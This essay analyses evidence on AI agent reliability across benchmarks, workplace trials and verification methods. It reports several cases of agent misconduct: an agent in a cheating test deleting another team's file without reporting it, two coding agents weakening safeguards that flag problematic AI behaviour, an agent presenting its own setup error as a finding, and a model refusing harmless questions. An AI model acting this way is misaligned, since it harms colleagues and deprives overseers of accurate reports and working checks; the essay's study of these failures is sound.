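The first version of the study appeared in February 2026. The current version covers 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web research and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. The study left out the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

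Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases. Overall reliability rose moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

| Dimension | Change in newer models |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Little improvement in whether repeated runs have the same outcome |
| Robustness | Near the maximum for tool failures and changed formats; modest gains for reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Much better calibration; discrimination better on tau-bench, but flat or worse on GAIA |
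| Safety | Far fewer violations, with wrong charges and refunds still the most common |

Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

The discrimination results matter most for replacing workers, because an agent that can identify its likely failures can hand those tasks to a person. On tau-bench, most models' confidence predicted which tasks they had got right no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

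These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one set of agent software. On the airline tasks, a single task accounts for almost four percentage points. The team calls its findings tentative in *New Paper*, the post announcing the study.

### How a flat consistency score can hide progress

The researchers designed their measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them. As a result, when an agent learns a task, its outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0 as its success rate rises from 0% to 50%, then climbs back to 1 as its success rate rises to 100%.

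Suppose an agent always succeeds at 40 of 100 tasks, succeeds half the time at 20, and always fails at 40. Its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 0.8. Its successor always succeeds at 60, succeeds half the time at 20, and always fails at 20. Accuracy rises to 70% and consistency stays at 0.8, but an employer can depend on the successor for 60 tasks instead of 40.

A constant lag between capability and reliability would also produce a flat consistency score. If every task takes six months to go from occasional to dependable success, and models begin to succeed at new tasks at a steady rate, the number of tasks they complete only some of the time stays the same. A growing lag would increase that number and lower consistency. The benchmarks' mix of difficulty complicates this, but little change in outcome consistency doesn't by itself show that reliability is falling further behind capability.

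Other parts of the overall score have different problems. Robustness to tool failures is already near 1, so it can't rise much even if models improve. Predictability partly depends on accuracy. An agent that knows only its average success rate scores 0.75 if that average is 50% and 0.91 if it is 90%, although it can't tell which tasks it will fail in either case.

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true at 100% accuracy, but reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and will probably stay that way, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. This is a good reason for a company to test consistency before using an agent, but it is less useful for forecasting. If researchers replace each benchmark once models master it, models will always look inconsistent on the current one, even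 if they are dependable on all the earlier ones.

### Reliability on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues ran each task three times with each of two kinds of agent software, for 23,392 runs in total. The open models they tested lost far more of their score on long software tasks than on long document tasks. Models that ranked high on medium-length tasks often ranked several places lower on very long ones, so a shorter test is a poor way to choose an agent for long jobs.

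Khanal and colleagues also measured how much success rates varied between tasks, and divided the variance for long tasks by the variance for short ones. The ratio was at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for the middle group. They interpret a high ratio as a sign of capability rather than instability, because a weak model that fails every long task has zero variance on those tasks.

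The strongest models had more "meltdowns", in which an agent's use of tools suddenly becomes disorganised. The researchers detect these from a jump in the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of the last five tool calls. Meltdowns occurred in up to 19% of a model's runs. The researchers attribute the higher rate in strong models to their attempting more ambitious plans. Giving agents a memory of earlier steps helped none of the ten models on long tasks and hurt most of them.

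### Easy questions, asked many times

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested whether models can do simple things every time. They wrote 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those in each family test the same skill with different details.

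Each of 18 models answered every question six times without tools. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four attempts each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
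| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 91.9% | 81.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one attempt but averaged 86% on the strictest measure. If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, they would have averaged about 61% on that measure. Their errors are therefore concentrated on particular questions.

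Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail such questions for lack of capability, because they get at least one answer right in nearly every family. That test is generous, since a model passes it even if it always fails one of the four questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining failures, however, seem to come from a few things it can't do rather than from inconsistency. Its scores for "at least one of four" and "all four" are almost identical, which means that it gets about 11 of the 544 questions wrong nearly every time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure comes from questions that a model failed all six times, and the other half from questions it failed only sometimes.

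About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its score on the strictest measure rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Users can therefore remove some of the inconsistency on text by paying for more computing power, but reducing visual errors requires better models.

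These percentages don't carry over to everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of seven earlier models had got wrong. The questions are also not quite as easy as the title suggests. People got 91% of the original questions (one per family) right, even though the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three of four people solved. In the larger draft set, when a question asked about an event that never happened, three of four people answered with the name of a real treaty. Nobody tested people on 16 attempts. If they had an independent 9% chance of error each time, they would get all 16 right only about a fifth of the time, though their real figure is probably higher. The best models don't score perfectly on this test, but there is no evidence that they are less reliable at it than people.

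### Cheating as a measure of conduct

A system can also appear to succeed by cheating, which is among the worst kinds of failure because the result looks fine. The security company Gray Swan tests for this by putting agents in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments and repeating each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

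Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives rates for the newest models, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives several other rates. The table lists them beside the strictest score from Humanity's First Exam.

| Model | Runs with cheating | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 86.9% |
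| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 68.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 56.8% |

Consistency and honesty are only loosely related. Gemini 4 Neon is much more consistent than Claude Opus 5.5 but cheats about twice as often. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates, which suggests that cheating depends on a company's training methods as well as a model's general ability.

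At the lowest rate, 0.8% per run, an agent has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 jobs if ordinary jobs offer as many opportunities to cheat as these scenarios, though they probably offer fewer. The results show that a forecaster can't infer a model's conduct from its capability score. But they cover only 20 models at one point in time, so we can't tell from them whether conduct improves more slowly than capability.

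### Whether reliability improves more slowly

Low scores on hard benchmarks are weak evidence that reliability is falling further behind capability. A model may fail because it lacks a skill, because it applies the skill inconsistently, or because the task is broken, as nearly half of the original airline tasks were. Repeating the same task partly separates the first two causes.

Comparing slopes can also mislead, because the result depends on where the scores start. Suppose an agent has the same chance of success on every task and every attempt. If its pass@1 rises from 10% to 40%, its pass^4 rises only from 0.01% to 2.6%, and reliability seems to lag far behind. If its pass@1 rises from 60% to 90%, its pass^4 rises from 13% to 66%, and reliability seems to improve much faster than capability. Both scores come from the same underlying success rate, so neither comparison measures reliability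 as a separate trait. The same caution applies to Princeton's charts, which compare accuracy in per cent with an index made of several unlike parts.

Failure rates are easier to compare. When errors are rare and independent, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is about k times the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly halves that chance. If the chance of at least one failure falls by a much smaller factor than the error rate, consistency is lagging. The appendix to *Humanity's First Exam* includes older models, which makes this test possible. None of the older models in the next table was among the seven that the researchers used to choose the questions.

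| Older and newer model | Fails one attempt | Fails at least one of four | Fails at least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6.2 Astra | 12.8% → 2.2% | 18.1% → 2.5% | 45.8% → 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 → 5.2 | 14.3% → 6.6% | 19.3% → 8.5% | 50.3% → 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 → 5.5 | 18.7% → 8.8% | 23.2% → 12.2% | 52.7% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash → 3.8 Flash | 16.2% → 12.9% | 24.2% → 18.3% | 55.3% → 43.2% |

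Between the two OpenAI models, failures on a single attempt fell by a factor of 5.8, failures on at least one of four attempts by 7.2, and failures on at least one of 16 by 6.0. The other pairs also improved at similar rates on the first two measures. Claude Opus is the main exception on the third measure, with failures falling by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2.1 on a single attempt. This is partly because Opus 5.5 refused to answer some harmless questions, which accounts for 4.4 points of its 37% failure rate.

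The same data give a rough idea of how long the lag is. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 91.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. About five months later, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.5% correctly on all four attempts. The newer model thus answered more questions correctly every time than the older one did even once. The same is true of the Fable and Opus pairs, but not of the two Gemini Flash models, which improved much less.

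On Karpathy's scale, the OpenAI models gained about three-quarters of a nine in those five months, far faster than the one nine every 20 to 30 months he remembered from Tesla. That pace is probably an overestimate, because the researchers selected questions that older models found hard, and newer models were likely to do better on those than on questions in general.

For short questions with definite answers, the data suggest that reliability lags capability by months, and the lag isn't obviously growing. The data don't settle the question for long or open-ended work. Overall reliability barely changed on GAIA, the more open-ended of the Princeton benchmarks, and nobody has yet published results in which several generations of leading agents repeat the same long, messy tasks many times. Such results are the evidence most needed to assess the argument that unreliability will delay AGI.

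The data also don't show whether agents can become reliable enough for dangerous work. In *New Paper*, the Princeton team argues that agents working alone where mistakes have severe consequences need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering. The team doubts that language models are on track to reach this. It tested agents on 26 airline tasks and 165 GAIA tasks, which are too few to measure such rates.

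The best evidence for the argument that unreliability will delay AGI is that newer models are no better than older ones at identifying their wrong answers on the GAIA benchmark, and some are worse. People therefore still have to check all of the models' work.

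## How AI does on real work

Benchmarks mostly leave out the people who assign work to AI and correct it, so they can't show how much of a job a company could hand over to AI. Since September 2026, OpenAI has published data on how often its own researchers have to help the agents they use. Other groups have tested agents on their own tasks, and studies have measured how much programmers finish with AI's help.

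An AI agent can fall short at work for reasons other than unreliability. It may lack information that every colleague has, or misjudge what a good result looks like. It may also do the task well for a company that hasn't found a way to use the result. A second attempt often fixes a careless mistake, and a better briefing supplies missing context. Neither usually fixes poor judgement, because the agent makes the same bad choice again. Slow adoption can be solved without improving AI. All of these problems limit AI's effect on the economy, but only mistakes that an agent makes some of the time or doesn't notice directly support the argument that unreliability will delay AGI.

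### How often OpenAI's researchers step in

Working without help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October 2026, twice the rate in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March | Completed without help, October |
|---|---|---|
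| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

They come from a November post by OpenAI, a sequel to its September post, *Research acceleration* (2026). For the September post, OpenAI had an AI agent classify each task as a success or a failure, left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI updated the method for the comparison between March and October.

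The lengths are estimates, so some tasks are probably in the wrong group. Leaving out uncertain outcomes also favours work that is easy to check, such as code that either runs or doesn't. The true rate for open-ended research could therefore be lower.

On the other hand, a task that needed help is not a failed task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes agents as failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks, but OpenAI's figure is that they completed 25% *without a person stepping in*. In the six months before the September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents and researchers together completed more than 70% of such tasks. (This is rough, because OpenAI changed its method in between.)

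A researcher may intervene to correct a mistake, to mention something the agent couldn't have known, or because they've changed their mind about what they want. Only corrections are evidence of unreliability, and the published intervention rates don't separate the three.

The rates vary widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Someone monitoring a training run knows roughly what problems look like. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system, so an agent probably needs to know more about how that system works. Such a large difference suggests that failures come more from missing skills or context than from random mistakes.

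It also means the average can change when researchers delegate different work. Suppose they give agents only these two kinds of task. The same agents would complete 36% of all tasks without help if monitoring made up 20% of them, and 52% if it made up half. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign. Its September data showed a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs, which would make the trend look too steep. Researchers were also delegating more high-level work, which would make it look too shallow.

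A change in the mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If the two success rates stayed the same, monitoring would have to grow from almost none of the tasks to 39% of them to lift the average to 46%. Agents most likely improved, but how much is uncertain.

OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly even though the agents often need their help. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. The median researcher's daily use in October would cost $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. Some of that increase may come from a switch to more expensive models, and the researchers are not neutral judges, since their company makes the agents. Still, people seldom rely this heavily on tools that take up more time than they save.

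The researchers still make the most important decisions themselves. High-level planning was a minimal share of what agents wrote in the September data, and OpenAI stated that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue. They might be reluctant to delegate these decisions because of incidents like the one OpenAI disclosed in October, in which two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. An incident like that is given no more weight in a success rate than a program that fails its tests.

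### How far real work is behind the benchmarks

Naam argues that the data from OpenAI and Google contradict forecasts based on METR's benchmark. He finds that AI's horizon on real work, meaning the length of task it can complete with 80% success, is tens of times shorter than the benchmark trend implies. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly than the trend between June and October.

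Naam's largest ratio uses an estimate, based on ECI scores, that the best models' METR horizon would have been 26.7 hours at 80% success on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, which is therefore about 12 minutes (26.7 × 60 ÷ 133). It is 177 times Google's horizon, which is therefore about 9 minutes. Naam takes Google's data from the model card, the document Google released to describe Gemini 4 Argon.

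The ratio of 133 compares OpenAI's agents with the best models from any company. When Naam matches the models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times the internal horizon for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. If the internal horizons are still 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, the matched benchmark horizons are between six and seven hours.

If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is 5.6 times shorter than its 50% horizon of 40 hours, as Mythos Preview's was, it is about seven hours, which is much easier to believe than 26.7 hours. It is therefore fair to describe the gap as "tens of times shorter", but not as "over a hundred times".

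OpenAI's published percentages imply a similar internal horizon. The two groups of tasks have midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale, and their October success rates were 46% and 35%. METR's curve drawn through those two points gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12 minutes.

The March rates give a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon would take 19 months to double. This difference is weaker evidence that reliability is falling behind capability than it looks, because both measured rates are well below 80%. The 80% horizon is therefore an extrapolation, and small changes to the data would shift it a lot.

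| Assumption | 50% horizon, March → October | 80% horizon, March → October | Doubling time at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates as published | 51 minutes → 2.2 hours | 13 → 16 minutes | 19 months |
| October rate for 4–8 hours is 32%, not 35% | 51 minutes → 2.3 hours | 13 → 28 minutes | 6 months |
| One task in five is impossible | 1.2 → 4.1 hours | 19 → 44 minutes | 6 months |

An error of three percentage points in one rate can cut the doubling time from 19 months to six. Naam had more data than these four percentages, but his 80% horizons could be wrong for the same reason if they also depend on a fitted curve. The growth of the 50% horizon is much more certain, because the October rates are close to 50%.

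Naam discusses three objections to his comparison, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong index to convert into time horizons. Some of its benchmarks have little to do with long software tasks, and the conversion adds its own error. This is a good reason to distrust the 26.7 hours, but it doesn't remove the gap. Astra's estimated seven hours comes from METR's own measurements and is still about 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

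Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable data. But a lead for Anthropic can't explain why OpenAI's agents do so much worse on OpenAI's work than on benchmarks. The lead among public models is also small. Claude Fable 5.2's ECI score is five points above GPT-6 Astra's, which is about four months of progress. Closing a 33-fold gap takes five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest pace. Anthropic's unreleased models could be further ahead, which would matter for forecasts of automated research because those depend on the leading company.

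The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow. If one task in five is impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time, and OpenAI's data would never show an 80% horizon longer than the shortest tasks. Removing the impossible tasks, as in the last row of the table, nearly triples the 80% horizon to 44 minutes, cuts its doubling time to six months, and shrinks the gap to Astra's seven hours to about tenfold. The one-in-five figure is invented, but even a modest share of impossible tasks would make Naam's gap look larger and his trend look flatter than they are.

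An hour of work may also mean different things in the two sources. METR's times come from newcomers, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as regular staff. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code, a task OpenAI estimates at two hours might take METR's newcomers 10 to 36 hours. That would reduce the gap from 33-fold to between two- and sevenfold. Most of the original gap would then come from missing context, because AI, like a contractor, starts each project without the knowledge that regular staff have built up.

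A company that wants to replace those staff cares about the shorter horizon, whatever the cause. Suppose automating research requires a 50% chance of finishing a year-long project without help. If the horizon starts at 2.2 hours and doubles every five months, agents would reach that level around the end of 2030, compared with the middle of 2028 on the benchmark trend. On these assumptions, using the horizon for real work delays the forecast by about two and a half years, and requiring a success rate above 50% would delay it further.

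### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, yet Epoch AI points out that AI's economic effects remained muted. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores rise on GDPval and two similar benchmarks, but they don't expect those scores to show that AI could do a whole profession.

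Epoch AI has tested AI models on its employees' tasks. Early in 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job, and AI failed every task. He predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described a larger trial with five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI graded their work by the standards it applies to staff.

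Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the items on the grading lists. Epoch AI would hand over a task only to a model that met 100% of them, and it would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models. None met the standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which have the highest ECI scores.

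A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is two-thirds of the way to doing the work, because errors compound across requirements as they do across steps. If a task had ten independent requirements, an agent would need a 99% chance of meeting each one to produce acceptable work nine times out of ten. Real requirements are not independent, and Hong and colleagues suspect that models mostly meet the easier ones.

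Most of their examples are failures of judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

Astra's mistake is also a failure of reliability in the broader sense, because the agent didn't notice it. A person who trusted its report would have published a false result. An agent that made the same error but flagged the empty answers would be far more useful, because someone could fix the setting in a minute. The cluttered chart is less dangerous because anyone can see the problem.

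Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch AI removed that task from the trial and now partly automates it. This is sensible for a group that wants to know what work remains to be automated, but the average score now leaves out the clearest success, which makes it a poor guide to how fast the automated share of the work is growing.

The Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, gives a better view of that growth. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and count it as a success only if a client would accept it as at least equally good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus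 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

That sixfold rise took about eight months, but better models explain only part of it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the testers also improved the software around the models. Agents could operate more than 30 professional programs and work for up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticised each result so the first could revise it. Even so, Fable 5 failed to satisfy the evaluators on five of every six projects.

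Inconsistency probably explains only some of these failures. A reader replying to Hong and colleagues cites a breakdown from the index in which 45.6% of failures involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. An unfinished file may come from a slip that a second attempt would avoid, but complete work that isn't good enough suggests that the agent lacks skill or taste. Since the index gives no credit for nearly acceptable work, it may keep rising quickly as many projects become acceptable at about the same time.

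### Tasks that depend on judgement

Newsroom America describes two of the judgement tasks that Kinniment and colleagues included in METR's November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

None of the designs was useful, which suggests that the models lacked the ability to produce one, at least by the standard METR's staff apply. If unreliability were the main obstacle, a few designs should have been good, because an agent that can do something inconsistently still succeeds now and then, as programming agents did long before people could depend on them. The staff's standard may be high, though, since experienced researchers discard many of their own ideas too. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton reliability study,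 welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

Designing a good evaluation is close to what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, so a lasting weakness at it would slow the automation of AI research even if agents wrote flawless code. The important question is whether agents' judgement is improving slowly or just started lower.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse the two. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check. His best example is a Redwood Research benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, which compares models' scores for each argument with experts' scores. Models have improved steadily, and if the trend since 2023 continues, they will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Models are also improving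 on a test of research taste, in which they design experiments that reach a goal with as little computing power as possible.

Todd also cites evidence from legal work. On a benchmark built by the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

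These examples are good evidence that AI's weakness at judgement isn't permanent. They are weaker evidence about work in general, because each is a task that somebody has found a way to score, and once a benchmark exists, companies can train models to do well on it. Rating someone else's argument is easier to score than producing an original one, and the models METR tested did worst when they had to produce something new. Todd's trend and METR's result are compatible if AI's judgement is about two years behind its technical skill and improving at a similar pace, but one test of evaluation design can't confirm the pace.

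If Todd is right about the two years, poor judgement delays AGI by a fixed amount. Agents can improve in judgement and reliability during the same years, so a forecaster should use the later of the dates when each becomes good enough, rather than add the two delays together.

### From faster coding to finished work

METR's trials with software developers measure whether AI saves time once a person has dealt with its mistakes. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, and they took 19% longer on those tasks than on the others. Beforehand they expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

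Unreliability was part of the reason. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time reviewing and cleaning up the code they did accept. Missing context also contributed, because the AI didn't know the unwritten conventions that the developers followed in these large, mature projects. Slow adoption can't explain the result, since the developers did use AI.

A follow-up with newer tools produced the low uplift estimates of 1.04 to 1.2. In February 2026 METR reported that developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both results were consistent with AI having no effect. The real benefit was probably larger, because the study lost developers who didn't want to work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR has also turned to other methods, such as automated analysis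 of the records that coding agents leave.

Developers went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster in less than a year, which counts against the view that unreliability will keep AI from being useful for long. But both trials came before most of the progress of 2026, and neither measured how much faster developers are with the agents they use now.

Faster coding doesn't necessarily lead to an equal increase in finished software. In a 2026 study of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, Demirer, Yang and Musolff found that activity rose by 180% but releases by only 30%, so each release involved about 2.2 times as much activity as before.

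One explanation is that much of the extra activity has little value, including repairs to code that AI got wrong. Another, which would apply even if AI made no mistakes, is that AI speeds up only the coding, and programmers still have to decide what to build, agree on it with other people and test it with users. If coding was 36% of the work and AI made it 2.8 times as fast, while the rest of the work took as long as before, releases would go up by 30%, as the study found.

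The two explanations lead to different forecasts. More reliable AI would remove the need for repairs, but it would do little about the other 64% of the work until it could do that work too. Some of the gap may also close without better AI, as teams change how they plan and release software. Releases are an imperfect measure, because a team that works faster may put more into each release instead of releasing more often.

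Companies that use AI agents mostly limit how much the agents do without human intervention. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners, studied 20 cases in depth, and found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. The developers named reliability as their biggest challenge, which makes this the most direct evidence from businesses that unreliability limits how they use AI.

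Such a limit is reasonable when errors compound, because a person who checks the work every ten steps can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. However, the survey dates from 2025, before agents improved enough to change Karpathy's mind, and companies may keep a limit for some time after they stop needing it. Some of the caution is about responsibility, since a bank may want a person to approve each payment however good the agent is.

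For 74% of the agents, developers relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. An agent's value to these companies therefore depends on how long checking takes as well as how often the agent is right. Suppose a task takes an employee an hour, and the employee has to do it from scratch whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time and its work takes six minutes to check, the employee spends an average of 18 minutes per task. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 62 minutes, slightly longer than doing the task without the agent.

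## Whether checking and repeated attempts can make up for errors

When checking is quick, an agent can try again until its work passes, so nobody else has to redo what it gets wrong. A very unreliable agent can then be part of a reliable system, which is the best reply to the argument that unreliability will delay AGI.

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its attempts are independent, and a perfect checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. The agent fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

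success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds on only 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of getting at least one right answer in ten attempts, and a 99% chance in 13. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes six or seven more attempts, which usually costs far less than the years of engineering that Karpathy's team at Tesla spent on each nine. But this calculation assumes independent attempts, a perfect checker and inexpensive retries, and few kinds of work meet all three conditions.

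### Attempts that fail together

An agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of a small Llama model that solves 27% of a set of 128 mathematics problems on one attempt. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never gets 44 of the problems right.

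Switching to another model is of limited help because models tend to fail on the same problems. Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics benchmark, 7.9% of programming problems and 12.7% of graduate-level science questions asked without answer options. Even someone who always picked the best of the models' answers would therefore score at most about 95% in mathematics and 87% in science. The 5.2% in mathematics is only 17 problems, and a few of those may have faulty answer keys.

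Retrying therefore helps only with inconsistency, but that is the main thing that critics of short timelines expect to persist.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 attempts and gets 300 right. The checker accepts all 300, but also accepts 10% of the 700 wrong answers, which is 70. Of the 370 accepted answers, 19% are wrong. In general, if the checker accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability f:

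error rate among accepted answers = f(1 − p) ÷ (ap + f(1 − p))

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. In the example, ten attempts produce a right answer about 80% of the time instead of 97%. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are wrong, for a checker that accepts every right answer.

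| Agent's success rate | Checker accepts 1% of wrong answers | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 66% | 90% |
| 30% | 2% | 19% | 54% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

A mediocre checker is enough for an agent that is already right 90% of the time, but it helps little when the agent is usually wrong. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time, the checker can accept only about one in 230 wrong answers if 99% of accepted answers are to be right.

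AI judges fall far short of that standard in Iyengar's data. When eight models judged answers to mathematics problems, they accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. Taking a majority of nine verdicts raised the share of wrong answers accepted to 53%, because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On a set of science questions, however, the extra verdicts helped by up to five percentage points.

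Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of judges provides:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between judges' errors)

Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the task was to judge how two sentences relate, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

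Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. These results weaken the suggestion, made in reply to Witkin, that AI reviewers could catch AI mistakes the way human colleagues catch each other's. The problem may persist as AI improves, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

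Tests of computer code catch errors better than AI judges do, but they also miss bugs. Iyengar found that basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by a weak 2023 model and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are subtler, so a fixed set of tests catches fewer of them. But Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong when a weak model writes them, because it writes many more wrong programs. They conclude that a weak model often can't match a strong one, however many times it retries.

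### The cost of an accepted answer

With a perfect checker, an agent needs 1 ÷ p attempts on average, so:

cost per accepted answer = (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) ÷ p

Suppose an attempt costs $2 and the agent succeeds 30% of the time. If an automatic check costs 10 cents, an accepted answer costs $7 on average. If each check instead takes $50 of an expert's time, the average is $173, nearly all of it for checking. Cheaper AI would hardly reduce that average, but an agent that succeeded 90% of the time would bring it down to $58.

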